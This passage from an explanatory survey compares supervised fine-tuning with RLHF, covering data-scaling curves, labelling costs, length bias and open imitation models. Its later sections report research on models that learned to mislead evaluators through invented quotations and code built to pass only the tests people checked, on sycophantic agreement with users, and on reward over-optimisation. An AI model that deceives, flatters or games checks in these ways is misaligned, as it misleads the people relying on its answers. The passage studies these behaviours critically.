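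OpenAI's post on that paper compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

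## Whether more demonstrations keep helping

Demonstrations taught a model when to say "I don't know" only after researchers matched them to what the model knew. Adding more ordinary demonstrations would not have had the same effect. Developers who are unhappy with an SFT model often have to choose between collecting more demonstrations similar to those they have, looking for different ones, and spending the money on comparisons.

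### Where the curve flattens

In a side experiment for the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on increasingly large samples of their filtered Stack Exchange answers. ChatGPT graded the models' responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grades stayed about the same even when the training set was 16 times as large.

Variety did make a difference. With 2,000 examples from each source, the model did significantly better after training on Stack Exchange, which covers topics from physics to cooking, than on wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two sites differ in other ways too. They concluded that extra data helps when it brings new kinds of prompt and the answers stay good. They also found that as few as six examples could determine whether a model was able to write text with a complex structure.

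OpenAI had seen something similar on a larger scale when Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers rated both models slightly below the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These two made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

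Both results rest on overall judgments of quality, which can miss improvements in reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with objective scores instead, and measured the curve separately for each task. They fine-tuned base models on 100 examples, then 500, 1,000 and so on until the data ran out, always with three passes. The scores followed a power law:

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$, so a large $b$ means a flat curve. For Llama 3 8B, the fitted curves give these values:

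| Demonstrations | $b$ | Score after 100 | Score after the full set | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 7.7 | 36 | 62 (7,500 examples) | +9.5% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 7.8 | 21 | 32 (2,700) | +9.3% |
| Instructions with many constraints (Conifer) | 11.9 | 46 | 64 (5,000) | +6.0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 21.1 | 38 | 49 (15,000) | +3.3% |
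| Coding | 23.4 | 33 | 40 (10,000) | +3.0% |

To raise its score by a tenth, the model would need about twice as many maths demonstrations but nine times as many coding ones.

The fits are rough. At 1,000 examples, the maths curve gives 48% and the model scored 46.5%. For questions that combine two facts, the curve gives 28% but the model scored 36%, on a test of only 100 questions. The maths curve would reach 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it has to flatten somewhere before that.

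A score that follows a power law keeps rising with more demonstrations, but each further point takes more of them than the last. On the maths curve, one more point takes about 25 extra demonstrations after the first 100, about 170 after 1,000, and about 970 after 7,500. A developer could reasonably call growth that slow a plateau.

The two instruction-following datasets, Dolly and Conifer, help explain LIMA's result. Raghavendra and colleagues tested models trained on each with IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints. A typical Dolly prompt asks how to start running, while a Conifer prompt might ask for advice on cold-calling investors and add eight requirements. According to the fitted curves, about 200 Conifer examples raise the IFEval score as much as all 15,000 Dolly examples. More data of the wrong kind barely helps, which could be mistaken for a limit on SFT.

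A flat curve can also mean that the base model already had the skill. Coding demonstrations did little for Llama 3 8B, but for Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker at coding, $b$ was 7.1 and doubling the data raised the score by about 10%. Both sides of the debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis can be right about the same curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe that supporters point to how few examples are enough to adapt a model, while critics point to how many it takes before performance stops improving.

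Raghavendra and colleagues also claim that large sets of reasoning demonstrations help a model absorb new facts later. They wrote 100 news items from after Llama 3's training data ended and used them to fine-tune both the base model and a copy already trained on questions that combine facts. On follow-up questions that required a second fact, such as who the father of a year's most-streamed singer is, the copy then scored 55% and the base model 37%. Before seeing the news, however, the copy had scored 27% and the base model 12%, so the copy gained 28 points and the base model 25. That is hardly a difference on 100 questions, so although the copy was better at such questions, it had not clearly become better at learning new facts.

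### A thousand worked solutions or a million

In 2025, work on reasoning revived the argument for small, carefully chosen datasets. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) used 1,000 worked solutions, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues) used fewer, and both reported strong results in competition maths. Both teams fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 32B that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, so their examples added to the many it had been trained on before. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues), from the same year, by contrast assembled more than a million examples.

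The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a dataset contains. LIMA's 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, or 750 each, while a long solution to a maths problem can run to many thousands. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that models generally learn more from longer solutions than from shorter ones, and that one study found length more important than the problem's difficulty. Another study found that solutions can be too long, and that the best length increased with task difficulty and decreased with model ability.

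Hou and colleagues test quantity more cleanly, because they used one collection of maths problems and varied the number of answers. Maths scores had levelled off by the time SFT had one correct answer per problem, but scores on the other reasoning tests were still rising at 138,000 answers, so a developer who tested only maths would have stopped adding answers too early.

Hou and colleagues' explanation is that larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods. This explanation depends on labels from a language model, which identified 138 methods in the solutions. Models trained on more answers per problem used the rare methods more often on the other tests and solved more questions with them.

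More problems did not always help, though. Training on about 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning gave better results on the other tests than training on about 15,000 that had not been filtered this way. Hou and colleagues suggest that learning from problems that are too hard for the model can hurt. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect with facts the model didn't know, but in their experiments the harm came only with long training.

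Ren and colleagues also trained a model on long worked solutions. With eight passes through the data, using eight times as many solutions raised the model's score on a maths competition by only about four points.

The base model seems to matter at least as much as the kind of task. Llama 3 8B kept improving at grade-school maths through thousands of demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.6% of problems from the same test before Hou and colleagues trained it, so fine-tuning could add little. Formatting stops improving early for almost any base model. A skill that the base model has only partly learned can take thousands of examples, and performance may still be improving when the data run out.

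### Comparisons at equal cost

Diminishing returns from demonstrations are a reason to buy preference comparisons only if those comparisons improve the model more for the same money. Stiennon and colleagues write in an appendix that a fair test against supervised methods would have meant using a similar amount of labeller time to collect high-quality demonstrations. They called this prohibitively expensive and left it to future work.

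The researchers paid labellers by the hour, and the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours. They didn't test SFT on summaries written in the same amount of labeller time, which would have roughly doubled the bill. If the comparisons took 3,000 hours in total, each took just under three minutes, which is plausible because labellers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. At ten minutes per summary, they could have written 18,000 summaries in that time. That is far fewer than the 123,169 in the Reddit collection, but the researchers had trained these labellers in what makes a good summary. It is still unknown whether SFT on those 18,000 summaries would have matched the model trained on feedback.

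In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made experiments of this kind cheaper by having language models imitate human judges. They created 13 simulated annotators by varying the prompts and models, and reversed a quarter of the judgments at random to mimic human inconsistency. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, compared with about $300 for a thousand human ones.

For one set of experiments they also paid for human comparisons. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, collected comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 prompts, and ran PPO on 20,000 more. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, reprint the win rates that human judges gave against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that the LIMA study calls DaVinci003:

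| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| The SFT model with best-of-N sampling | 50.7% |
| The SFT model after PPO | 55.1% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the demonstrations raised the model's score by 2.4 and PPO added 0.4. These figures don't show which kind of data is better to collect, because the PPO model had the comparisons in addition to the demonstrations. They do suggest that the order matters, because the first demonstrations help a great deal and the next 10,000 help much less. Comparisons should be judged against those next 10,000.

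At 30 cents each, 10,000 human comparisons cost about $3,000. If a carefully written demonstration costs $5, which is only a guess, the same money would buy 600, adding 6% to the model's existing set. That would raise the score by about 0.8% on a curve as steep as the one for maths, and by 0.3% on one as flat as Dolly's. At these prices, comparisons look like the better purchase once a developer has a decent set of demonstrations. But their returns also diminish. In the Reddit study, each doubling of the comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

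Comparisons between answers lose most of their cost advantage when a language model does the work, since it can write an answer for about as little as it costs to judge two. Sharma and colleagues matched the prompts, and Hou and colleagues matched the number of answers and therefore most of the computation. These tests came closest to equal budgets, and SFT was competitive in both. However, neither team accounted for the cost of human labour, and the argument for comparisons is strongest when people write and judge the answers.

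#### Supervised baselines that used comparisons

The supervised models in these comparisons do not always rely on supervision alone. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose the final versions of the FLAN and T0 models as well as their own SFT model. For GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's request, and they used the reward model to choose between the results.

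Choosing one of 16 versions of the model, say one for each pass through the data, provides at most four bits of information, far less than PPO gets from the same reward model. But the choice may have mattered, because a developer with only demonstrations would probably have stopped after one pass and ended up with a worse model. InstructGPT's win rate over the SFT baseline therefore probably understates how much comparisons contributed in total.

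### Whether imitators can exceed their demonstrators

The demonstrations in AlpacaFarm came from text-davinci-003, which was also the opponent. A perfect copy would have won half the time, so the SFT model, at 44%, was already close to its demonstrator, and more of the same data could apparently have raised its win rate by only a few points. Meta's Llama 2 team believed that, in general, a model trained on demonstrations cannot write better than the best writers of those demonstrations.

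Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found an exception. They trained a model to predict the next move in records of chess games, with no reward for winning, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They also proved that sampling at a low temperature can make this possible. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it generates text. At temperature $T$, the model uses

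$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1/T}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, a model samples from the distribution it learned, and at $T = 0$ it always gives the most likely answer. Suppose that on every question 60% of demonstrators give the right answer and 40% give a wrong one, and that different people are wrong on different questions. A perfect imitator is right 60% of the time at $T = 1$, 69% at $T = 0.5$ and 98% at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 0$ it is always right, even though every demonstrator is wrong on 40% of the questions.

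Everything depends on how the errors are spread:

| Demonstrators | Right when sampling at $T = 1$ | Right when giving the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% are right on every question | 60% | 100% |
| 60% share the same error on every question | 40% | 0% |
| All are right on 60% of questions and share an error on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| 30% are right on every question, and the rest split evenly among seven errors | 30% | 100% |

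The right answer has to be the most common one, but it doesn't need a majority. The demonstrators' average skill is a poor predictor of the outcome, since the groups in the first and third rows are equally good on average but only one of them yields a better model.

This mechanism works well in chess. Suppose a player blunders on one move in 20, and most players see the danger in any given position. The player finishes a 40-move game without a blunder only 13% of the time. A model that always makes the most common move would never blunder, because in each position it copies the players who saw the danger.

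Sampling at low temperature is equivalent to a form of RLHF. The formula for $\pi_T$ is the ideal RLHF solution when the reference is the SFT model, the reward is the logarithm of the SFT model's own probability, and $\beta = T/(1-T)$. This reward favors answers that are popular among the demonstrators, so the method helps only to the extent that more popular answers are better.

#### What this means for Llama 2's cap

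Language models have sometimes outscored their demonstrators this way. In the news part of Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers scored T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the news sites' highlights. Its summaries averaged 5.92 out of 7, against 5.54 for the highlights, at almost the same length. T5 copied 69% of its word pairs from the article, against 37% for the highlights, many of which contained details that were not in the article. A model can't predict such details, so its most probable summary is unlikely to include them, which may be why T5 scored higher. However, OpenAI's own supervised model, trained on the same highlights, scored only 5.40, so models don't always outscore their demonstrators.

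There was no such gain on Reddit posts. The researchers ran all their models at temperature zero for the final tests because it worked best, but the largest supervised model's summaries still lost most comparisons with those of the Reddit users it had learned from. If the users' summaries had been flawed in unrelated ways, the most likely summary should have done better. Many of the users' summaries probably shared a fault, such as leaving out what the writer took for granted. The model may also have imitated them poorly.

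We can estimate how much people's errors overlap from the labellers in the same study. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the figure for three would have been 81%. Real crowds seem to fall between the rows of the table.

Meta's cap is therefore too strong as a general claim. A group of demonstrators can know more than any one member, and a model run at a low temperature can avoid their occasional typing errors, arithmetic slips and misremembered dates. But Meta's contractors worked from shared instructions and probably under similar time pressure. Where most of them wrote too briefly or missed the same point, the model's most likely answer would have the same fault, and more demonstrations from the same people would only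 make that answer more probable.

Comparisons can help in this case. Suppose that 5% of writers answer a trick question correctly and the other 95% all give the same wrong answer. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates the right answer. If judges who see both answers prefer the right one 90% of the time, RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ raises its share from 5% to 81%. If the judges are fooled as often as the writers were, RLHF lowers the right answer's share below 5%.

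## How much of RLHF's measured advantage is better answers

RLHF can be only as good as the judges whose preferences it learns from, and most studies use the same kind of judges to evaluate it. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, both ranked answers for training and rated the finished models. RLHF trains a model to produce answers these judges prefer, while SFT trains it to match demonstrations, so part of RLHF's measured advantage may come from the choice of test.

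Suppose a judge's choice depends on the sum of two scores, one for how good an answer is and one for surface features such as length and a confident tone. If RLHF raises each score by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the RLHF model a 73% win rate over the SFT model. A model that raised only the quality score, by 1 point, would have the same win rate. If the judge ignored surface features, the RLHF model's win rate would fall to 62%.

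The problem matters a great deal when the reader needs a true answer, and less when the whole purpose is to please the reader, as with a birthday message.

### Length

Some of RLHF's measured advantage may come from longer answers. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, so training a model on that reward somewhat favors writing more than readers want.

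Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's effect comes from longer answers. They trained LLaMA 7B models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, with prompts designed to make one worse.

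The researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. If PPO only made long answers more common, the reward within each band would stay the same. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content entirely:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

With the target length $L$ set at 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 earns 0.5, whatever they say. As a further check, they took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm compared each method with the SFT model:

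| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT and then PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, PPO with length as the only reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The reward for length did about as well as the reward models trained on preferences. The 2% estimate for WebGPT is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers were similar in length. However, it rose only to 15% when a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer.

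The judges did not simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Removing the KL penalty made the length-trained model's answers even longer, but they won no more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, but little of it can be attributed to the preference data.

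These reward models were also weak. The one for WebGPT predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, and only 52.6% after the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers weren't preferred more often. Balancing left less data to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. On Stack, balancing lowered accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, which shows that the reward model there had learned more than length.

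#### What length control did to the rankings

The version of AlpacaEval current in 2024 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the fixed opponent, on 805 instructions. The test was easy to game. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression much like the one Stiennon's team had used for summaries:

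$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh(\Delta\ell / s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first two terms measure the overall quality of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. Because tanh flattens out, an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero gives the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones.

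After controlling for length, the biggest falls in the ranking were among open models trained with RLHF or similar methods. A version of Mistral that was trained with DPO and picked the best of 16 answers went from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. These changes suggest that some developers of open models had gained places by making their models wordier, but they don't count against preference training in general, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF too.

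The correction may remove some of the credit for real improvements, such as when preference training teaches a model to include a useful warning that makes its answer longer. The main evidence for the corrected scores is their agreement with another preference test, Chatbot Arena, where internet users vote for the better of two answers. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that those users may pay more attention to surface features than to facts.

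### Convincing answers and correct ones

Tasks with known right answers let researchers compare what people approve with what is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison on questions about long stories and articles and on programming problems. They used PPO to further train SFT models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on human judgments of arguments about the passages. For programming, they had found that people mostly check a program with a few simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

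They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and paid them more for correct judgments. The evaluators saw answers the model gave before and after PPO, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and could consult the passage or run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
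|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators would have done better by tossing a coin.

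Before PPO, the reading model often argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and backed wrong answers with more convincing evidence. In one case, it invented quotations containing economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests people thought of. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The SFT model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

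#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result, which looks like the strongest evidence that RLHF's advantage is an illusion. During training on the reading task, the program cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. According to a check with GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, could not check its answers. As a result, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

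Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was the main problem.

They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, which is less drastic. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair point about the evaluators, who had three minutes, while a passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the passage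 from the model.

The two results are fairly consistent. A reward trained on ordinary preferences can make a model more accurate when both the model and the reward model have access to the facts. Otherwise, it can make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. When Wen's team trained on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

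### Agreeing with the user

Judges may also like sycophantic answers, which agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each question, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake got the higher average score.

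The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how much a preference like this can matter. Suppose the SFT model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time. If the reward favours agreement by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e$, and the rate rises to 40%. If the reward favours correction by the same amount, the rate falls to 8%. If the reward favoured agreement on 35% of questions and correction on the rest, the overall rate would stay near 20%, even though the model had become much more sycophantic on that 35%.

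When Shapira and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from an SFT model, sycophancy rose on the questions where they had found that the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons this way.

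The cause of sycophancy is still in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks several kinds of sycophancy across the stages of training and rejects the idea that preference data are responsible. People seem less indulgent than current assistants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Demonstrations written by people might therefore teach less flattery than comparisons do.

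### Over-optimisation and variety

Training too hard on an imperfect reward eventually makes answers worse, as Stiennon's team saw with summaries. Recent papers found the same pattern with other rewards. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions from a reward based on rubrics, or lists of criteria. Its score on a separate, trusted measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score on the training measure kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's answers grew by 86 words on average and gained a lot of legal jargon. Its answers to 141 of 320 test questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

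Neither reward came from human comparisons, so the numbers don't measure how much RLHF typically loses. Developers can also limit the damage by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less over-optimisation with each round, but the benefit levelled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

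Over-optimisation doesn't necessarily inflate win rates from human judges, because they may notice the decline in quality, as they did in the Reddit study. Their votes are misleading only when the judges share the reward model's mistake, as Wen's evaluators seem to have done.

Ordinary preference tests don't detect a loss of variety, because judges see only one answer from each model and can't tell whether it would give nearly the same answer every time. Kirk and colleagues measured this loss after RLHF, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why prolonged reinforcement learning tends to favour narrow, repetitive patterns. SFT keeps more of the variety, but its scores on these tests don't reflect that.

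### What survives stricter tests

Summaries of Reddit posts provide the strongest evidence for RLHF, because most of its lead over SFT remained after correcting for length. The judges could read a whole post in a minute or two, so they had a reasonable chance of noticing errors.

InstructGPT did about as well with labellers who had taken no part in its training, so it is unlikely that the model had learned one team's quirks. But the new labellers may well have shared biases with the original ones, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

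RLHF's results are mixed on tests that don't depend on anyone's preference. On TruthfulQA, RLHF was far ahead of SFT for OpenAI's largest model but hardly ahead for the smallest. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the RLHF models invented information more often than the SFT models. *Self-Rewarding PPO* reports that training Llama 3 8B with a reward model learned from comparisons improved its score for following explicit constraints, which a program can check, by less than three points.

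Chandna's rise from 49% to 72% is a large gain on an objective test, and the reward came from ordinary votes. But the SFT model had only limited training and started at chance, so more or better demonstrations might have produced some of the gain.

A rough calculation suggests how much length could contribute to the best-known result, InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model. That win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1. If length accounted for a third of the difference, as it did for summaries, the win rate at equal length would be 66%. If only 27% of the difference remained, as with the reward gain in Singhal's dialogues, it would be 57%. The 66% figure seems the better guess, because OpenAI used similar methods and closely supervised labellers in both the summary study and InstructGPT.

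For long answers to general questions, much less of RLHF's measured advantage may come from better answers, at least with reward models as weak as Singhal's. For difficult programs that people check in ten minutes, Wen's results suggest that RLHF may raise approval without improving the programs.

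## How far open models got on demonstrations alone

Biased judges make it hard to say how much RLHF improves a model's answers. We can also learn what SFT can do from open models, because most teams that built them in 2023 couldn't afford human comparisons and trained on demonstrations alone. Some of these models came close to commercial assistants. Whether this is evidence in favour of demonstrations depends largely on who wrote them.

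### Collections of language tasks

The first big public sets of demonstrations were collections of language tasks such as FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the BigScience collaboration. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on each. Both resulting models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, but labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

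Two comparisons give different estimates of how far the FLAN and T0 models fell short of the SFT model trained on contractors' answers. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4% of the time, only a little less often than it beat FLAN and T0, which suggests a small gap. But in direct comparisons with the SFT model, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. These win rates correspond to gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale, about the size of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model. By the direct comparisons, replacing public tasks with the kind of prompt that customers write helped about as much as adding RLHF.

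### Answers copied from stronger models

*Self-Instruct* (2022) proposed having a model write the demonstrations instead of expensive contractors. A pretrained model without instruction tuning invents tasks and answers them, a filter removes the bad examples, and the model trains on the rest. The method needs neither a reward model nor a better model to learn from.

Alpaca, from Stanford, kept this way of inventing prompts but took its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Vicuna learned from ChatGPT conversations that people posted on ShareGPT. WizardLM's data came from a model that wrote increasingly varied and complex prompts, and Orca's data added model-written explanations to FLAN tasks. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's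 Bard, and many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, chat servers and a research dataset. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

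Tests with right answers gave a different picture. On general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the models that had imitated ChatGPT's conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, in per cent:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
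| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model. SFT could improve this skill when the demonstrations covered it.

The drop after training on general conversations has more than one possible cause. The test requires an exact match, and a model that has learned to chat may put a correct answer inside a longer sentence. The model may also have learned to guess, as Schulman and Goldberg had warned. Gudibande and colleagues cite both and suggest that developers might be better off not imitating a model that knows more than their own.

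The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time. The model with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the substance completely wrong. Crowd workers with little time or expertise could easily miss such errors.

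Adding more data of the same kind soon stopped improving ratings from people and GPT-4, while using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models, and that matching ChatGPT by imitation would take a far more varied dataset, much closer in size to a pretraining dataset.

Developers have since moved in both directions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an SFT stage with 27 billion tokens of answers, 180 times as many as in Gudibande's largest set. The Allen Institute for AI used about 2.3 million demonstrations for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Many of the answers came from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that after SFT alone the model scored 94.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which is hard to explain by style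 alone. The "false promise" in Gudibande's title therefore describes what imitation achieved with the data and base models of 2023, and later results don't support it as a general rule.

### Preferences inherited from the teacher

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were both trained with RLHF, so results from models that imitate them can't show what demonstrations teach without any RLHF. A student trained on such a teacher's answers never sees the comparisons or the reward learned from them, but that reward has shaped every answer it copies. In the example of plain and ornate writing, RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the share of plain answers from 20% to 95%. If a student learned to match that teacher perfectly through SFT on its answers, it would also write plainly 95% of the time.

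Vicuna therefore benefited indirectly from the people who ranked answers for ChatGPT. As with the GPT-4 demonstrations in Sharma's study, the success of a model trained to imitate another can't show that developers could have done without the rankings. The imitating model also picks up the rankers' mistakes, such as favoring long or confident answers.

Models trained on ChatGPT's conversations inherited some of its safety behavior. Gudibande's models became less toxic as they trained on more of these conversations, apparently because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the Allen Institute's Tülu models, measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about 14 groups of people. Before SFT, LLaMA 30B wrote toxic text 85.7% of the time. After SFT on a mixture of human-written data the rate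 was 34.5%, and after SFT on ShareGPT conversations it was 0.1%.

Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT wrote toxic text 27.7% of the time on the same test. The two training sets also differed in much more than who wrote them. The human-written mixture included FLAN, whose short answers to classification and translation tasks probably contain few examples of refusing a request.

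#### Answers written by people

Only human-written demonstrations test whether SFT can work without comparisons, and there are fairly few public results on them. The software company Databricks released one such dataset, Dolly, with about 15,000 prompts and answers. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) left Dolly out of the training data for Tülu 2 because models trained on it had done badly in earlier tests.

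*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) released a large collection of human-written conversations so that researchers outside the big companies could study alignment. The first Tülu models used 34,795 examples from it. For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues kept only 7,708, by taking the highest-rated path through each branching conversation. OpenAssistant's own annotators gave the ratings, so even these demonstrations were chosen partly by human judgments of quality, much as LIMA's were chosen partly by Stack Exchange votes.

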